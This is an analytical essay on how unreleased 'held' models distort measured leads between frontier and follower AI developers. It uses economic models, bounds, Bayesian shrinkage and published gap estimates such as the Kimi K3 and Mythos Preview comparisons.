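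| True lead | Leader's hold | Measured lead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 1.7 months | +0.7 months |
| 3.3 months | 2.0 months | 3.3 months | 0 |
| 6 months | 2.8 months | 5.2 months | −0.8 months |
| 10 months | 4.0 months | 8.0 months | −2.0 months |

The estimate is right only when both companies hold for 2 months, which happens when L = (H_B − h)/k, or 3.3 months here. It overestimates smaller leads and underestimates larger ones. If the leads in a sample average 3.3 months, the two companies' mean holds are equal and the errors average zero, but the measured leads still vary less than the true leads.

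This error also distorts changes in the lead, which a constant difference in holding periods does not. If the true lead grows from 4 months to 8, the measured lead grows from 3.8 months to 6.6, so the analyst misses 30% of the growth.

An analyst who knew h, k and H_B could calculate the true lead from L = (M − H_B + h)/(1 − k). The answer depends heavily on k. With the same h and H_B, a measured lead of 8 months corresponds to a true lead of 7 months if k is zero, 10 months if k is 0.3, and 14 months if k is 0.5.

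The follower's hold could also depend on the lead. If it is h_B + k_B L, the measured lead is (1 − k + k_B)L + h_B − h, so the distortion that scales with the lead disappears if k_B equals k. That seems unlikely, because once the leader has released its model, a follower has less reason to withhold the same capability, however far behind it is.

In the limiting case, the leader releases only when the follower does. Its hold is then L + H_B, which means that k is 1 and h equals H_B, and

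M = L − (L + H_B) + H_B = 0.

A leader would look level with the follower whether it was three weeks or two years ahead, and no one could tell which from release dates alone, however many they had.

### Economic models of when to reveal a breakthrough

Economists model similar decisions in races for patents and scientific credit as *preemption games*, in which each player chooses when to act and acting first brings an advantage. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that secretly work on an innovation. Improvements arrive at random, research has a running cost, and either firm can end the race by patenting what it has. Each firm patents once the value of its innovation passes a threshold, which falls over time because each firm increasingly fears that the other is about to patent.

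Hopenhayn and Squintani compare this race with a team that shares its information and profits. If each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation, the team waits longer than the competing firms because it has no rival. This supports the idea that competition shortens holds. They also find that, under certain conditions, the race ends sooner when each firm can see the other's progress, because one firm's fear of losing makes the other hurry too. By the same reasoning, secrecy about internal AI models would make holds longer.

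The two firms in this model are equally able. In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) also consider researchers who differ in ability. Each researcher makes breakthroughs in private and decides how long to develop them before publishing. The more efficient researcher always develops ideas for longer than the less efficient one.

That is the closest theoretical result to a positive k, but it concerns a developer's ability, not its lead in a particular case. It suggests that a generally faster developer waits longer before release on average. It does not imply that the developer waits longer at the levels where its lead is larger, since it cannot observe a rival's private breakthroughs.

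A leader can respond only to the lead it believes it has. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) analyses a game in which a player learns that a competitor is present only when the competitor moves. AI companies know more than this about each other, partly through rumours, but they still make mistakes. Buck and Anders write that DeepSeek V3 was much better than most people seem to have expected, including employees of American AI companies. If a leader with a k of 0.3 overestimates its lead by five months, it holds its model 1.5 months longer, and the measured lead shrinks by 1.5 months although the true lead has not changed.

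Research on scientists offers some evidence that competition makes people publish sooner. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins. They predicted how many citations each project would attract from facts known before it began, then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising projects were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

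The comparison with AI is loose, because those two months include work that improves the result. A developer that cuts such work short may release a weaker model rather than the same model sooner.

### What AI developers say and do

Buck and Anders apply the argument to AI companies. They write that OpenAI's lead has shrunk considerably since ChatGPT appeared, and that the company can probably no longer hold a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. They expect holds to get even shorter in the near term. But a company that pulled ahead, for example because its models sped up its own research, would feel less pressure to release if it was confident of being "solidly ahead". In the formula's terms, they expect k to be positive but don't estimate its size.

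OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a disputed example of a rival affecting a release date. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and brought it forward because of competitors.

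OpenAI released the model on 11 December. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI also said selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks. If The Verge was right, competition shortened the hold by at most 20 days, the time between the release and the end of December. OpenAI also feared it was behind, so the case does not show how a confident leader would behave.

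Anthropic has promised in writing to make its holds depend on its lead. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the case in which the company has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead".

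Suppose a significant lead means more than three months, and the rival holds its models for two months. If Anthropic's safety work was still unfinished when its lead fell to three months, it would release three months before the rival reached the same level. The measured lead would be 3 + 2 = 5 months, whether the true lead was 6 months or 20. But if the safety work took only four months, Anthropic could release after four months, and a true lead of 20 months would be measured as 18. The hold may therefore grow with the lead only until it is long enough to finish the safety work, which a formula with a constant k cannot represent.

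The promise is narrow. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research had roughly doubled the pace of progress. The promise also covers development, and pausing development would shorten the true lead at later levels rather than hide it.

Anthropic makes the opposite argument for situations in which rivals are close. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it, if the company slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, it would fall behind, and less responsible developers could take the lead. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

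Governments can also delay releases. AI Futures Notes lists two cases from 2026 in which the US government restricted deployment: export controls on Claude Fable and limits on the public release of GPT-5.6. A rule that delays the most capable models by a fixed time raises h. It raises k only if the government lifts the restriction when a rival catches up.

### Would a leader release at once anyway?

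An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and models go out of date quickly. Since GPT-4, models have kept the top score on Epoch AI's index for a median of about seven weeks, so waiting a month could use up more than half of a model's time at the top. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views* cited the pressure to make money, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities as reasons to expect release. If these pressures are strong enough, even a developer that is far ahead releases as soon as it can, and k is zero.

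In the earlier example, if each month of waiting cost 12 units in lost sales, the leader would release at once whether or not it had a close rival, because even the first month is worth only 10. With a cost of 5, the leader still waited two months longer when no rival was near. Lost revenue therefore always makes waiting less attractive, but it removes the effect of the lead only if each month's loss exceeds the value of the first month's wait.

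The seven-week figure also overstates the cost of a delay to a company far ahead of its rivals. Without a close rival, only the company's own next model can replace its current one, and the company chooses that release date too. Many of its customers already pay for its older model, so a delay mainly costs it the extra revenue the new one would bring. Those customers could leave if an equally good rival model were available.

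A larger reward can delay disclosure. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patent rights can make firms wait longer if research is costly enough compared with developing the innovation. Stronger rights make the present innovation more valuable, but they also increase the value of waiting for a better one. This effect is probably weaker for AI, because a company can release a model and keep improving it, whereas Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that a patent ends the race.

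The known cases give mixed evidence that developers with larger leads hold models longer. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about half a year when no rival was close, but it had finished training the model before ChatGPT created a mass market. Anthropic did not offer the general public a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview until nearly seven weeks after OpenAI had released one with about the same general score. Lost sales did not force Anthropic to release immediately, but a large general lead cannot explain the wait. Its lead in cybersecurity, its stated concern, may have been larger.

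Revenue probably keeps k close to zero for ordinary models, which need only a few weeks of testing. A positive k is more plausible for models that a developer considers dangerous or can use to speed up its own research, because the developer has more to gain from holding them longer.

### Data that would show whether k differs from zero

The direct test requires the leader's attainment and release dates and the follower's attainment date for many capability levels. An analyst could plot the leader's hold against the true lead and fit a line, whose slope would estimate k. Suppose k is 0.3, true leads have a standard deviation of 3 months, and holds vary by a further 2 months for unrelated reasons. The analyst would then need about 20 independent levels for the slope to be two standard errors above zero.

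Using measured leads instead of true ones could give the wrong answer, because a hold that happens to be long also shortens the measured lead, which pushes the slope down. In the same example, if the follower's holds also have a standard deviation of 2 months, the expected slope is −0.17, although k is +0.3.

If the follower's attainment dates are missing, it is better to count from the leader's attainment to the follower's release. This interval equals L + H_B, so it excludes the leader's hold. The expected slope is 0.21, which is too small but has the right sign, and about 30 levels would distinguish it from zero. This assumes that the follower's holds are unrelated to the lead and to the leader's holds.

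A clear positive slope would not prove that the leader waited because it was ahead. If the follower learns from the leader's public model and always matches it four months after release, the true lead is H_A + 4 months. Every extra month of holding then adds a month to the lead, so the slope is 1 even if the leader ignores its rivals. The slope could also be positive if dangerous models tend to come with both large leads and long safety tests.

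Planned release dates would help distinguish these explanations. If a rival unexpectedly launches a strong model, the leader's expected lead shrinks at once, but the danger from its own unreleased model doesn't change. Comparing a company's internal schedules from just before and just after several such launches would show how far it moved its release dates in response. Such schedules for GPT-5.2 could settle the disagreement between OpenAI and The Verge.

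Hill and Stein used two other methods that analysts could adapt. They compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, and found that the link between a project's promise and poor quality was weaker in the publicly funded groups. They also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who believed they had more competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Analysts could similarly ask staff at AI companies how long they would test the same model if a rival were one month behind or ten months behind.

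Some of the missing dates may become public. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. The date of that determination would give a minimum length for the holding period. But the promise covers only one developer, and few of its models are likely to qualify.

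## How uncertainty about the holds widens the range of possible leads

Until more attainment dates are public, an analyst who wants the true lead has to work with rough ideas of how long each side waits. Turning the formula round shows how to use them:

L = M + H_A − H_B.

Each month of uncertainty about either hold adds a month to the range of possible leads. The examples below start from a measured lead of four months, which is also Epoch AI's average for open-weight models in early 2026. The ranges for the holds are illustrative. Documented cases make holds of several months plausible for leaders but give little guidance on followers' holds.

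### Bounds without probabilities

Suppose the measured lead is 4 months, the leader holds its model for between 1 and 7 months, and the follower holds its model for between 0 and 2. The true lead is shortest if the leader held for 1 month and the follower for 2, which gives 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 months. It is longest if the leader held for 7 months and the follower released at once, which gives 4 + 7 − 0 = 11 months. The true lead could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 11 months.

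Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a range but not to a single value. Charles Manski has developed the approach since the late 1980s. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the usual procedure of starting with the data alone, adding assumptions step by step, and reporting how each one changes the range.

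For a measured lead of four months, the steps might look like this. A negative lead means that the follower attained the level first.

| Assumption | Possible true leads |
|---|---|
| Holds cannot be negative | Any length, in either direction |
| Neither hold is longer than 12 months | −8 to 16 months |
| The leader holds for 1 to 7 months, the follower for 0 to 2 | 3 to 11 months |
| The same, and the leader holds at least as long as the follower | 4 to 11 months |
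| The two holds are equal | 4 months |

Anyone who reports a true lead of "four months" without a range for the holds is relying on the assumption in the last row. Manski calls giving exact figures on so little support "incredible certitude". He also argues that people with different views can often agree on weak assumptions. One analyst may believe that the leader held its model for two months and another that it held for six, but both can accept the assumption in the third row and so agree that the leader was at least three months ahead.

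The width of the range for the true lead is the sum of the widths for the two holds, here 6 + 2 = 8 months. The leader's missing attainment date matters more, because learning it would narrow the range to two months, while learning the follower's would narrow it only to six.

If an analyst has to give a single figure, the midpoint of the range is the safest choice. Dominitz and Manski (2024) recommend such midpoints for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, because they minimize the largest possible error. The midpoint here is 7 months, which is wrong by at most 4 months, whereas the uncorrected figure of 4 months could be wrong by 7 months.

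Critics often complain that worst-case bounds are too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, and that the statistician William Cochran gave up a similar method for surveys because its results were so conservative. For example, a New York Times/Siena College poll in the summer of 2024 called more than 113,000 voters, got answers from 1,532, and reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. By Dominitz and Manski's formula, the typical error could be as large as 49 points if pollsters knew nothing about the people who did not answer.

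Bounds on leads can be just as unhelpful. If both developers' holds could be anything from 1 to 7 months, the true lead lies between −2 and 10 months, so we can't tell who was ahead. Manski is right that researchers should then accept that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted, but this does not help someone who has to make a decision anyway.

For decisions, he recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. Suppose a safety measure brings a net benefit of one unit for every month the true lead exceeds six, and an equal net loss for every month it falls short. If the lead is between 3 and 11 months, adopting the measure could lose 3 units and rejecting it could forgo 5, so adopting it is the minimax-regret choice. An analyst who took the measured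 lead of four months at face value would reject it.

### Adding probabilities

An analyst can say more by assuming how likely each length of hold is. For a quantity with known limits and no other information, NIST's *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty* recommends a *uniform* distribution, in which every value between the limits is equally likely. Its mean is the midpoint, and its standard deviation is half the distance between the limits divided by √3.

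The leader's hold of 1 to 7 months then has a mean of 4 months and a standard deviation of 1.7, and the follower's hold of 0 to 2 months has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the two holds are independent, the true lead has a mean of 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 months and a variance of 3 + ⅓, so its standard deviation is 1.8 months. There is a 90% probability that the true lead is between 4.1 and 9.9 months.

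The measured lead is too small unless the leader's hold was between 1 and 2 months and the follower's was even longer. That is true of one twenty-fourth of the equally likely combinations, so the measured lead is too small with 96% probability.

These figures depend on two assumptions that the bounds did not need. The first is that all hold lengths are equally likely. NIST calls this a reasonable default, but suggests a triangular distribution when values near the middle are more likely than those near the limits. With triangular distributions, the mean stays at 7 months and the standard deviation falls from 1.8 to 1.3 months. NIST's *Standard deviations from assumed distributions* warns that the assumptions behind such methods may not be valid, and advises users to consider how they affect the result.

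The second assumption is independence. Molinari points to a branch of probability theory that finds what can be said about a sum when only the separate distributions of its parts are known. Applied to the two uniform distributions, it gives these results:

- The mean true lead is 7 months however the holds are related.
- The standard deviation is 1.2 months if the leader's longest holds always go with the follower's longest, and 2.3 months if they always go with the follower's shortest.
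- The probability that the measured lead is too small is between 83% and 100%.

The direction of the error is therefore fairly certain even if the holds are related, but much less certain if the range assumed for the follower's hold is wrong. The two-month limit reflects the view that Chinese and open-weight developers release quickly, which rests mainly on Nathan Lambert's judgement.

### When either side might hold longer

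Now suppose the analyst has no idea which company holds its model longer, and treats both holds as independent and uniform between 1 and 7 months. The expected correction, H_A − H_B, is zero, so the best estimate of the true lead is still four months. But the correction could be anything from −6 to 6 months. The 90% interval for the true lead runs from −0.1 to 8.1 months, and there is a 6% chance that the follower reached the level first.

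Another analyst might know that the two companies always hold for the same length of time, but not how long that is. Each hold could still be anything from 1 to 7 months, and the expected correction is again zero. But because equal holds cancel out, the true lead is exactly four months. The two analysts know equally little about each company's hold and give the same best estimate, yet the first has an interval eight months wide and the second has no uncertainty about the lead.

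| What the analyst knows | Mean true lead | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The holds are equal, but of unknown length | 4 months | 4 months |
| The holds differ by up to 1 month, in either direction | 4 months | 3.1 to 4.9 months |
| Each hold is between 1 and 7 months | 4 months | −0.1 to 8.1 months |
| The leader's hold is between 1 and 7 months, the follower's between 0 and 2 | 7 months | 4.1 to 9.9 months |

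(In the second row, every difference from −1 to +1 month is equally likely.)

If there is no reason to think either side holds longer, as in the third row, the estimate can stay at four months, but the margin of error can't stay the same. The holds may still differ, whereas in the first row they cancel out. Under NIST's guidelines for physical measurement, a correction for a systematic effect adds its own uncertainty to the result, even when the correction is zero.

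The last two rows also show that a wider interval does not always go with a larger correction. Good evidence that the leader holds longer moves the estimate by three months, but gives a narrower interval than knowing nothing about the follower.

### Doubt about a developer's usual hold

Comparing more releases may reduce the uncertainty, but how much depends on its source. A hold can be long because of something particular to that release, such as a fault that testers found late, or because the company is always slow.

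Suppose the analyst's doubt about each company's usual hold has a standard deviation of 1.5 months, and individual holds vary around the usual one with a standard deviation of 2 months. If everything is independent, the variance of the error after averaging n pairs of releases is

2 × 1.5² + (2 × 2²)/n = 4.5 + 8/n.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same, because the analyst is comparing the same two companies each time.

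| Pairs of releases | Error from variation between releases | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 0.9 months | 2.3 months |
| 100 | 0.3 months | 2.1 months |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 months |

This is the same kind of bias as in the earlier example, where the leader holds one month longer on average, but here the analyst does not know the size of the bias or even its direction.

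An error about the holds that biases all the cases in the same way doesn't show up in the scatter between them. If the true lead is the same at ten levels, the usual margin of error, calculated from that scatter, would be 0.9 months, less than half the typical error of 2.3 months.

In Manski's terms, doubt about the usual holds is an identification problem. Such problems "cannot be resolved by collecting more data" and require better data. His standard example is a survey with missing answers, where interviewing more people adds both answers and gaps. Similarly, each new AI model adds a known release date and an unknown attainment date.

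Election polls show that persistent errors of this kind can be large. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most reported margins of error implied. Across all the elections, the errors centred on zero, so polls favoured neither party overall. But polls of the same election tended to err in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, partly because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to predict who will vote.

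The difference in pre-release holds might average zero across all pairs of AI developers but still be two months, year after year, for the one pair an analyst is studying.

Pollsters also have the advantage of learning the true result after each election. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues think this is why polls show no lasting bias towards one party. Nobody announces an AI developer's true lead, so an analyst whose estimates are always two months too short may never find out.

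Analysts also cannot simply double their margins, as the polling result might suggest, because the right multiple depends on the number of pairs. In the table above, the total error is 1.3 times the error from variation between releases for one pair, 2.6 times for ten and nearly 8 times for a hundred. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, discussed *Disentangling Bias and Variance*, which he co-wrote. A reader objected there that bias does not usually depend on sample size, so no fixed multiple can be right, and Gelman agreed.

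A few attainment dates would help more than any number of release dates. If the analyst learned the length of four past holds for each company, chosen at random, the uncertainty about each company's usual hold would fall from 1.5 months to 0.8 (assuming normal distributions), and the smallest error that averaging could reach would fall from 2.1 months to 1.2. The random choice matters because a company may be more willing to disclose some holds than others.

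### Why surprising measurements mislead

Even if there is no persistent difference in holding periods and measured leads are right on average, an analyst may go wrong by taking the most striking leads at face value.

Suppose the true lead is two months at 20 of 100 capability levels and six months at the other 80. In each group, the measured lead is correct at half the levels, four months too short at a quarter and four months too long at a quarter, so the errors average zero. The measured lead is then two months at 30 levels, 10 where the true lead is also two months and 20 where it is six.

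- Of the 20 levels with a true lead of two months, half are measured correctly. That makes 10.
- Of the 80 levels with a true lead of six months, a quarter come out four months too short. That makes 20.

When the measured lead is two months, the true lead is therefore six months in two thirds of cases, and its mean is 4.7 months. Short true leads are rare in this example, so most short measurements result from errors.

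The general method uses a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true lead was before the measurement. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 6 months and a standard deviation of 3, and so a variance of 9. Suppose also that the measurement error follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of 8. (Two independent holds, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7 months, would give about that variance.) The best estimate of the true lead is then a weighted average of the prior mean and the measured lead, in which the measured lead has the weight

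9/(9 + 8) = 0.53.

A measured lead of 1 month is 5 months below the prior mean of 6, so the estimate is 6 + 0.53 × (−5) = 3.4 months, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because the estimate is closer to the prior mean than the measurement is. A measured lead of 4 months, which is closer to the prior mean, rises only to 4.9. Measurements above the mean shrink too, so a measured lead of 11 months falls to 8.6.

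If the analyst is also unsure of each company's usual hold, as in the table above, the error variance for one pair rises to 12.5. The analyst then gives the measurement less weight, and a measured lead of 1 month implies a true lead of about 3.9 months.

The same problem arises wherever people choose among uncertain estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The paper proposes Bayesian methods like this one as the remedy. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) similarly explains that the largest few of many estimates are likely to be much too high.

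Commentary on AI can select in this way too, since a follower that seems to have almost caught up is more newsworthy than one that is as far behind as usual. If the true lead is six months at each of ten levels, and the measured leads have independent errors with a variance of 8, the smallest measured lead will average only 1.6 months. Someone who writes about only that comparison would report that the gap had nearly closed when it hadn't changed.

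### Is the prior arbitrary?

The 3.4 months depend on a prior that the analyst made up, and other priors give very different answers for the same measured lead of 1 month and error variance of 8.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Estimated true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 5.4 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.4 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.9 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.9 months |
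| 9 months | 3 months | 4.8 months |

But an analyst who refuses to choose a prior and reports 1 month has in effect chosen one too. One month is the best estimate only if every lead, even one of twenty years, was equally plausible beforehand. Few people who follow AI believe that, so almost any prior they would defend implies some shrinkage.

A better reply would be to estimate the prior from data. *Empirical Bayes* methods, such as Tweedie's formula, do this by using many similar cases to learn how the true values vary. For AI leads, however, release dates alone are not enough, because the variance of measured leads is the variance of true leads plus the variance of the error, and release dates don't show how large each part is. If measured leads have a variance of 17, true leads could account for 9 and error for 8, which would turn a measured lead of 1 month into an estimate of 3.4 months.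 The split could also be 15 and 2, which would make the estimate 1.6 months. The average of past measured leads is also a poor prior mean if leaders usually hold their releases longer than rivals do, because it is then too short by the usual difference in holds.

A prior based on the past can also be out of date. If the follower has caught up, the analyst will recognise it later because of shrinkage. The delay is short if the errors are independent, because each new measurement adds to the evidence. Four measured leads of 1 month in a row would lower the estimate from 3.4 months to 1.9.

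When one company may persistently hold its models longer than the other, even unlimited comparisons can't fully determine the lead. Suppose two analysts have priors for the lead with means of 6 and 3 months, both with a standard deviation of 3 months, and an unlimited number of comparisons gives an average measured lead of 1 month. If both are sure that the companies' usual holds are equal, both end up at 1 month. If their doubt about the usual holds leaves an error variance of 4.5, as above, they end up at 2.7 and 1.7 months, still a month apart. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) describes the same problem in economics, where a prior for something the data cannot reveal generally affects the answer however large the sample is.

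The objection is therefore partly right. Some prior is unavoidable, and when a measurement is surprising, a moderate prior is better than none. But readers should be able to see how much the answer depends on it. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* favours giving the range of possible values alongside the Bayesian estimate. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) also calls it prudent to report such ranges, because with enough data they do not depend on the shape of the prior.

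For the measured lead of 1 month, an analyst could report an estimate of 3.4 months, state the prior it relies on, and add that if each developer's hold lasted between 0 and 7 months, the true lead could be anywhere from −6 to 8 months. All five estimates in the table fall inside that range. A reader who rejects the prior can still use the range, and its width shows how little one pair of release dates establishes when both holds are so uncertain.

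## Published lead estimates, corrected for holding periods

Most published estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight or Chinese models between three and ten months behind the best closed or American ones. All of them are based on release dates, so the true lead is L = M + H_A − H_B. The estimates use different criteria for when two models are equally good, and the criterion determines the capability level at which the holding periods matter.

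### How the estimates are built

Epoch AI's two main estimates are both averages of daily gaps, but Epoch AI defined equal ability differently for each. The comparison of open and closed models in early 2026 gives a gap of 4 months if a closed model counts as ahead only when it is significantly better, and 6 months if an open model counts as level only when it has the higher score. For the comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap between the two countries averaged 7 months from 2023 to December 2025 and ranged from 4 to 14 months.

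In a count like this, the gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model for 70 days, so the gap grew by 70 days over that period. A comparison on the follower's release day leaves out this waiting time. Holds affect both methods in the same way.

Government testers usually match a new model to an older one, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

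The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 separate cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks.

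Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind closed models on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber ability.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models since 2023 | 3 months |
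| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Threshold analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
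| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

### Kimi K3 and the hold that matters

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. American companies had launched these three models between 7 and 49 days earlier, so some observers concluded that China had caught up.

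scaling01 disagreed, partly because Moonshot's selection included no serious mathematics tests and no cybersecurity tests. Using results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, the commentator calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is between GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released 161 days before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which it had released 133 days before. Counting from the weaker model overestimates the gap and counting from the stronger one underestimates it, so the gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave 6.1.

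In later joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 also trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, though it outperformed GLM-5.2, The Decoder reported. NIST cautions that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

All these comparisons use models that had a full or limited release. scaling01 includes Claude Mythos Preview, with a score of 161, but this doesn't change the estimated gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because the United States had a model as good as Kimi K3 by February or March 2026, whether or not Anthropic also had a much better one. The relevant holding period is therefore how long a US developer had a model at the level of GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4 Pro before releasing one. If OpenAI had reached the level of GPT-5.3 Codex a month before releasing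 it, the upper figure would rise from 5.3 to 6.3 months, before any correction for Moonshot's own holding period.

A better unreleased model can still change the backward-looking gap if the leader had it before releasing the model that was later matched, because a model that scores 161 has also reached every lower level. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. If that version was already as good as GPT-5.4 Pro, the lower figure rises from 4.4 to 4.7 months. The upper figure stays the same because GPT-5.3 Codex had been public since 5 February.

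In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview scored 57% on a benchmark of software exploits, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap in scores between GLM-5.2 and the best American model, from 19 percentage points to 36. But GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability matches that of Opus 4.6 either way, so the gap in months is the same.

### The forward-looking gap

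R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. That was the backward-looking gap at R1's release, and it turned out to be the forward-looking gap as of o1-preview's release. No follower has yet matched the leader's newest models, so an analyst has to forecast the current forward-looking gap.

That forecast depends heavily on Mythos Preview. By extending the trend line for the best Chinese models, scaling01 predicted they would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's limited launch. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai gave 8.6 and 8.8 months. These estimates may be too short because, as scaling01 acknowledges, choosing the two fastest-improving Chinese companies may introduce selection bias.

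A rough calculation gives a similar figure for Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 5.5 points below Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year, so at that rate Moonshot needed about 4.8 more months to match it. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview 3.3 months before Kimi K3, so the total is about 8.1 months.

The forward-looking gap can exceed the backward-looking one because the two depend on different rates of progress. If the leader is D points ahead and both developers improve steadily, the backward-looking gap is D divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking gap is D divided by the follower's rate. For example, if the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year while the follower gains 12, the backward-looking gap is 6 months and the forward-looking gap is 8 months. Mythos Preview further increased the difference between the two gaps because it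 was well above the earlier trend.

The start date is where the leader's hold enters. The table counts to the same forecast date, 7 March 2027, from three possible starts.

| Start of the count | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|
| First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | 12.4 months |
| Limited launch of Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 11.0 months |
| General release of GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about the same, 23 April 2026 | 10.4 months |

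The first row assumes that the February version was already at level 161. It also includes the follower's holding period, because the trend line for Chinese models uses release dates. If a Chinese company holds a model at that level for half a month before release, the true lead is 11.9 months. Uncertainty in the forecast matters more than either of these issues. scaling01's 90% band for the 11-month figure runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months, even with the score and launch date of Mythos Preview taken as exact.

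When a Chinese company releases a model at level 161, analysts will be able to replace this forecast with a backward-looking gap, and the holding period of the American model at that level will affect the result. Those who use general release dates will measure a gap about two months shorter than those who count from 24 February.

### Do unreleased models make the gap look too small?

The caveat that closed developers hold back their best models is common. Epoch AI attaches it to its estimate, and scaling01 makes a similar argument about American companies. (Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.)

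The caveat is clearly right about the gap in points, unless open developers are holding back better models too.

A published gap in months understates the lead only if the leader held back its model at the matched capability level for longer than the follower did. More safety testing at American companies, faster release by Chinese labs (if Nathan Lambert is right) and the follower's weaker reasons for waiting would all make the leader's holding period longer than the follower's.

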